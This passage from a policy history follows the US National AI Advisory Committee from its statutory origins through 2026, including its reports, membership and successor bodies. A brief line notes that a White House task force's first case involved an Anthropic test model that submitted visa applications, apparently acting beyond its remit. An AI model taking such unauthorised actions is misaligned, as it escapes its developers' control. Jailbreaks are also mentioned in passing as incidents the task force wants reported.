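Section 5104 does not require anyone to respond to NAIAC. FACA may partly fill this gap. It requires the President to respond within a year to public reports from committees that advise the President. This duty seems to cover NAIAC, which is such a committee and is exempt only from FACA's rules on expiry. At least on paper, then, NAIAC is owed a response from a higher official than the 2017 bill provided for.

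### Where the shared wording came from

Despite these differences, several of NAIAC's subjects closely resemble passages in the 2017 bill. Comparing them with H.R. 6216 shows which ones were already in Johnson's bill and which came later:

| Subject | 2017 bill | Committee's duties in H.R. 6216, March 2020 | Section 5104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal responsibility | "responsibility for any violations of laws" by an AI system | Absent | "responsibility for any violations of existing laws" by an AI system |
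| Workforce | "possible effect of technological displacement" | Absent | "possible consequences of technological displacement" |
| Government operations | Health care, cybersecurity, infrastructure and disaster recovery | Absent | The same four fields in the same order |
| Rural areas | "enhance opportunities in rural communities" | Absent | "enhance opportunities" in urban, Tribal and rural communities |
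| Foreign rules | "compatibility of international regulations" | Absent | "compatibility of international regulations" |
| Artificial general intelligence | Advice on its development | Progress towards it | Progress toward it |

H.R. 6216 gave the committee nine subjects, and the law has thirteen. The four additions (legal responsibility, the workforce, government operations and rural communities) all have counterparts in the 2017 bill. The passage on government operations is the best evidence of a connection. The 2017 bill and the law both contain the clumsy phrase "operations in various areas of government operations", followed by the same four examples, and it is hard to believe that two groups of drafters came up with it separately. The wording on international regulations is almost as strong evidence. In the 2017 bill it is part of the item on legal rights, but in the law it ends an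 item on cooperation with allies that is otherwise nearly identical to the one in H.R. 6216.

The reference to artificial general intelligence, by contrast, was already in H.R. 6216. Johnson's committee may have taken the idea from the FUTURE of AI Act, since Olson sponsored both bills, but the subject was common enough by 2020 that the overlap is weak evidence. Unlike the 2017 bill, the law does not define the term.

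Other late changes brought the law closer to Cantwell's bill. H.R. 6216 had the Secretary of Energy appoint the committee, but the final law gave the job to the Secretary of Commerce. The law also requires geographic diversity among the members, as the 2017 bill did. Its law enforcement subcommittee must consider whether the use of facial recognition needs "additional oversight, controls, and limitations", which is almost the wording of the civil rights item in S. 3771, the 2020 version of the bill. The law also mentions urban communities, and S. 3771 had added cities to the committee's subjects. These similarities suggest that the 2020 version is the more likely direct source.

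Horn's amendment of July 1, 2020 still had the Secretary of Energy and the original nine subjects, so all these changes came after that date. They could have come before the House vote on July 21 or during the later negotiations with the Senate. The negotiations seem more likely, because they gave senators a chance to change a text the Senate had not passed. In a joint statement that December (House Science Committee, 2020), Johnson and Lucas thanked the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cantwell was the senior Democrat, among others, for contributing to the legislation.

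The wording strongly suggests, but does not prove, that part of section 5104 descends from the FUTURE of AI Act. The drafters could have taken the same phrases from another bill that had borrowed them first.

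## The National AI Advisory Committee at work, 2021–2026

NAIAC started slowly. The National AI Initiative Act became law less than three weeks before President Biden took office, and his Commerce Department did not call for nominations until September 2021. The committee still had no members on January 1, 2022, when its first report was due. The department announced the first 27 members on April 14, 2022, in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. They first met on May 4 and published their first report a year later.

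| Date | Event or deadline | Days after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2021 | Deadline under West and Allen's proposal | 180 |
| September 2021 | Call for nominations | 243–272 |
| January 1, 2022 | Legal deadline for the first report | 365 |
| April 14, 2022 | Commerce names the members | 468 |
| May 4, 2022 | First meeting | 488 |
| June 25, 2022 | Deadline under the 2017 bill | 540 |
| May 2023 | First report | 850–880 |

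A 180-day deadline would have passed two months before the government asked for nominations. The 2017 bill's 540-day deadline would have left the members 72 days to write a report on all of AI policy. More than half of the delay came before anyone had been appointed, so a shorter deadline would have helped little unless it also made the Secretary of Commerce act faster. NAIAC would have met the deadline in the 2020 version of the bill, which ran from the committee's establishment.

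### Members, staff and money

Miriam Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, became chair, and James Manyika of Google became vice chair. Two of the other members had taken part in the debates of 2017 and 2018: Victoria Espinel of the trade group BSA, and Jack Clark, who had since left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

Without reserved seats, industry did better than it would have under the 2017 bill. In this comparison, industry includes Espinel's trade group:

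| Group | 2017 bill (19 voting seats) | NAIAC's first members (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 6 (32%) | 13 (48%) |
| Academia | 5 (26%) | 7 (26%) |
| Civil society and other nonprofits | 6 (32%) | 6 (22%) |
| Labor | 2 (11%) | 1 (4%) |

The only labor member was Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions. The committee shrank to 26 members by its first report and 23 by May 2024.

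NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, filed in September 2024, sets the size at 9 to 35 members. They normally serve three-year terms, without pay, and the Secretary can remove them at any time. The charter puts NIST's costs at about $750,000 a year for travel, meetings and contractors, plus the equivalent of two full-time staff. It also calls for at least two meetings a year.

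The charter also requires a NIST employee to prepare and approve every agenda, which is more control than FACA requires over a committee that advises the President.

### The first report

In its first year the committee held three public meetings and divided its work among five groups covering trustworthy AI, research, the workforce, competitiveness and international cooperation. Each member sat on two of these groups. The committee's report, NAIAC (2023), contains 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions.

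Many of the actions concern how the government organizes itself. NAIAC asked the White House to fill its vacant AI posts, appoint a chief responsible AI officer and create a council on emerging technology. It also asked that the Initiative Office be given enough money "to fully enact their mission". The office was one of the two recipients of NAIAC's advice, so this request suggested that the system Congress had designed was not working well.

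Other recommendations ranged from better labor statistics to immigration reform and an international coalition on AI and climate. This breadth recalls Zach Graves's objection that a single committee would have too much to do. The report still did not cover AI in criminal justice, because the law enforcement subcommittee's members had only recently been approved.

In its second year, NAIAC began to meet in public nearly every month and to issue short memos on single subjects, including five sets of recommendations in October 2023. This partly addressed Graves's worry about depth and West and Allen's worry about delay, since the committee no longer had to finish a general report before giving advice. By January 2025 it had produced 33 documents, which NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists by title and month.

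### Safety, incidents and general intelligence

In October 2023 NAIAC recommended "Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems". The Commerce Department soon launched the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, and by December the committee was publishing advice on how to implement it. The launch followed so quickly that the department had probably been planning the institute already, so the timing is only weak evidence that it acted on the recommendation.

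A second memo, from November 2023, called for adverse event reporting to monitor emerging risks from AI. Such reporting is common in medicine, where doctors and drug companies report suspected harms to a regulator, which can then spot patterns that no single hospital would see. The closest federal counterpart for AI came in October 2026, when a White House task force, described below, began planning a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). There is no sign that the task force took the idea from NAIAC. Its plan also covers trouble at AI companies, whereas adverse event reporting usually covers harm to the people who use or encounter a product.

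Progress toward artificial general intelligence is one of NAIAC's statutory subjects, but none of the 33 titles mentions it. The closest are a set of findings on the potential future risks of AI and a statement on existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), both from October 2023. In a one-page summary of its work, NAIAC said the statement affirmed that a focus on existential risks "should not detract from addressing existing risks and opportunities of AI". There, NAIAC was advising the president on priorities, not on how close general intelligence might be. The committee later formed a working group on "AI Futures", which covered preparedness and competitiveness.

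### The law enforcement subcommittee

The subcommittee on law enforcement joined NAIAC's public meetings in October 2023, almost three years after Congress ordered its creation. Its ten members included an assistant chief of the Miami police, an executive from the data company Palantir, an official of the American Civil Liberties Union and several professors. The full committee had to discuss and approve the subcommittee's advice before it could go to the President.

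Several of NAIAC's recommendations in 2024 dealt with secrecy, EPIC's main complaint in 2017. Federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. In February NAIAC proposed narrowing two exceptions to the inventories, one for "sensitive law enforcement" uses and one for common commercial products. A broad reading of either could keep a good deal of police technology off the public lists. The committee also wanted agencies to publish their policies for high-risk AI and summaries of how they used it. In September it made recommendations on testing law enforcement tools in the field.

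In a March 2024 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to manage the risks of AI, especially to people's rights and safety. The February recommendations are unlikely to have shaped much of it, since they came only a month earlier. In its one-page summary, NAIAC does not credit any agency with adopting the proposals on law enforcement.

### How much influence did it have?

The committee's main claim to influence rests on President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on October 30, 2023, five months after the committee's first report. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) pairs the committee's recommendations with passages from the order and calls them "corresponding" actions. The one-page summary goes further, saying the order "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations".

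Some of the order's provisions closely match NAIAC's recommendations. NAIAC had asked for senior AI officials in every agency, and the order required each agency to designate a chief AI officer. NAIAC had also proposed a council to coordinate policy on emerging technology, and the order created one for AI alone.

Other matches between NAIAC's recommendations and the order are much looser. NAIAC wanted an accredited university to train civil servants in digital skills, on the model of the military academies. In the passage NAIAC cites, the order only directs officials to identify the kinds of AI talent the government most needed and to speed up hiring. On the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan to give researchers shared computing power and data, the order credits "past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force", a separate body whose plan NAIAC had recommended carrying out.

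Some NAIAC recommendations that matched government policy may have reflected what the administration was already considering, since White House officials briefed the committee during its first year. NAIAC probably gave these policies useful support, but the published comparisons do not identify a policy that the government would have dropped without it.

The committee also said its work had been cited as a foundation for the Future of AI Innovation Act, an April 2024 Senate bill whose sponsors included Cantwell and Young.

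### The second Trump administration

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. NAIAC was already preparing a report for him on ten priorities and voted on the text on January 28. In March, Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* described the report as ready to send to NIST and the Secretary of Commerce, who would pass it to the White House.

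The ten subjects were the workforce, public awareness, education, science, health, government, small businesses and nonprofits, standards and governance, "AI for the American people", and law enforcement. Safety, civil rights and international cooperation had no separate headings, although each could have come up under another subject. A person familiar with the report expected its release within days or weeks. It is unclear whether a final version came out.

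In February 2025 the Commerce Department ended 14 discretionary advisory committees, which no statute required it to have. It could not end NAIAC in the same way because Congress had ordered the committee's creation, and Commerce still listed NAIAC in September 2026. The committee's charter lasts four years instead of the usual two and runs until September 2028 unless the government ends or renews it sooner.

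The committee still legally existed, but it may not have been very active. NIST's web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, last updated on July 22, 2026, showed no scheduled meetings. On the page, NIST invited nominations for the committee and the subcommittee and said that members might have to advise on subjects in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. People had to write to NIST to find out who the members were.

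The number of sitting members is therefore not public. The original appointees' three-year terms would have ended in the spring of 2025, but the Secretary could have reappointed them or chosen others, so the missing list does not prove that the committee is empty. Without the list, outsiders cannot easily judge whether the membership is "fairly balanced", as FACA requires. The date of the last meeting is also unclear. The committee's last well-documented action was its vote on the ten priorities.

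NAIAC may have missed the three-year deadline for its next report. If only the May 2023 report counts, the next was due by May 2026. The ten-priority report would have met that requirement if Commerce delivered it. If the *Year-Two Insights Report* of May 2024 also counts, the next is due by May 2027.

### Who advises the President now

Trump has turned to other bodies for advice on AI. The most prominent with outside members is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which he re-established by executive order in January 2025. It can have up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership in Science* (2025). Unlike NAIAC, it still has a public profile, and the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes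 its members as the country's "foremost luminaries" in the field.

Trump did not name its first 13 members until March 2026. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reported that almost all were current or former chief executives of technology companies. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen. The physicist John Martinis was the only university scientist. In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members came from universities. The White House said it would appoint more people, but the first group had no one from a union or a civil rights organization. The co-chairs were David Sacks, then the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser.

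On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a second body, a task force he called the "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists as members Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) includes the Vice President, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and Sacks. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

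The task force must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. This deadline is shorter than the one West and Allen proposed but easier to meet, because the group did not have to recruit outside experts. It held its first official meeting on October 15, eleven days after the announcement, whereas NAIAC first met 488 days after the law creating it was enacted. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the 120 days began when the members adopted their charter at that meeting, so the report is due on February 12, 2027.

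At the same meeting, the task force asked PCAST for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". NAIAC's statutory subjects include safety, security and accountability, but the task force instead asked a council made up largely of technology executives. Some of them run companies that would be subject to any resulting rules.

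The task force has more practical influence than an outside committee because its members run agencies. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and Michael took charge of the planned reporting system. The group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cited a White House account that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will also run a working group on a voluntary accord AI executives had signed the month before.

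FACA's rules on openness should apply to PCAST, which has members from outside the government. The task force is probably exempt because its members are federal officials, with the possible exception of Sacks. Ruberry described him in October as the "former" AI czar, and if he no longer holds a full-time or permanent part-time federal job, his membership could bring the task force under the law. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups and companies. If it is exempt, it can do so in private.

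On November 2, 2026, the watchdog groups CREW, Public Citizen and POGO sued the Defense Department over Project Meridian, a panel on the future of warfare. Its announced members include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. The groups' *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the panel has outside members and had met at least twice behind closed doors without following FACA. Emil Michael is one of the defendants.
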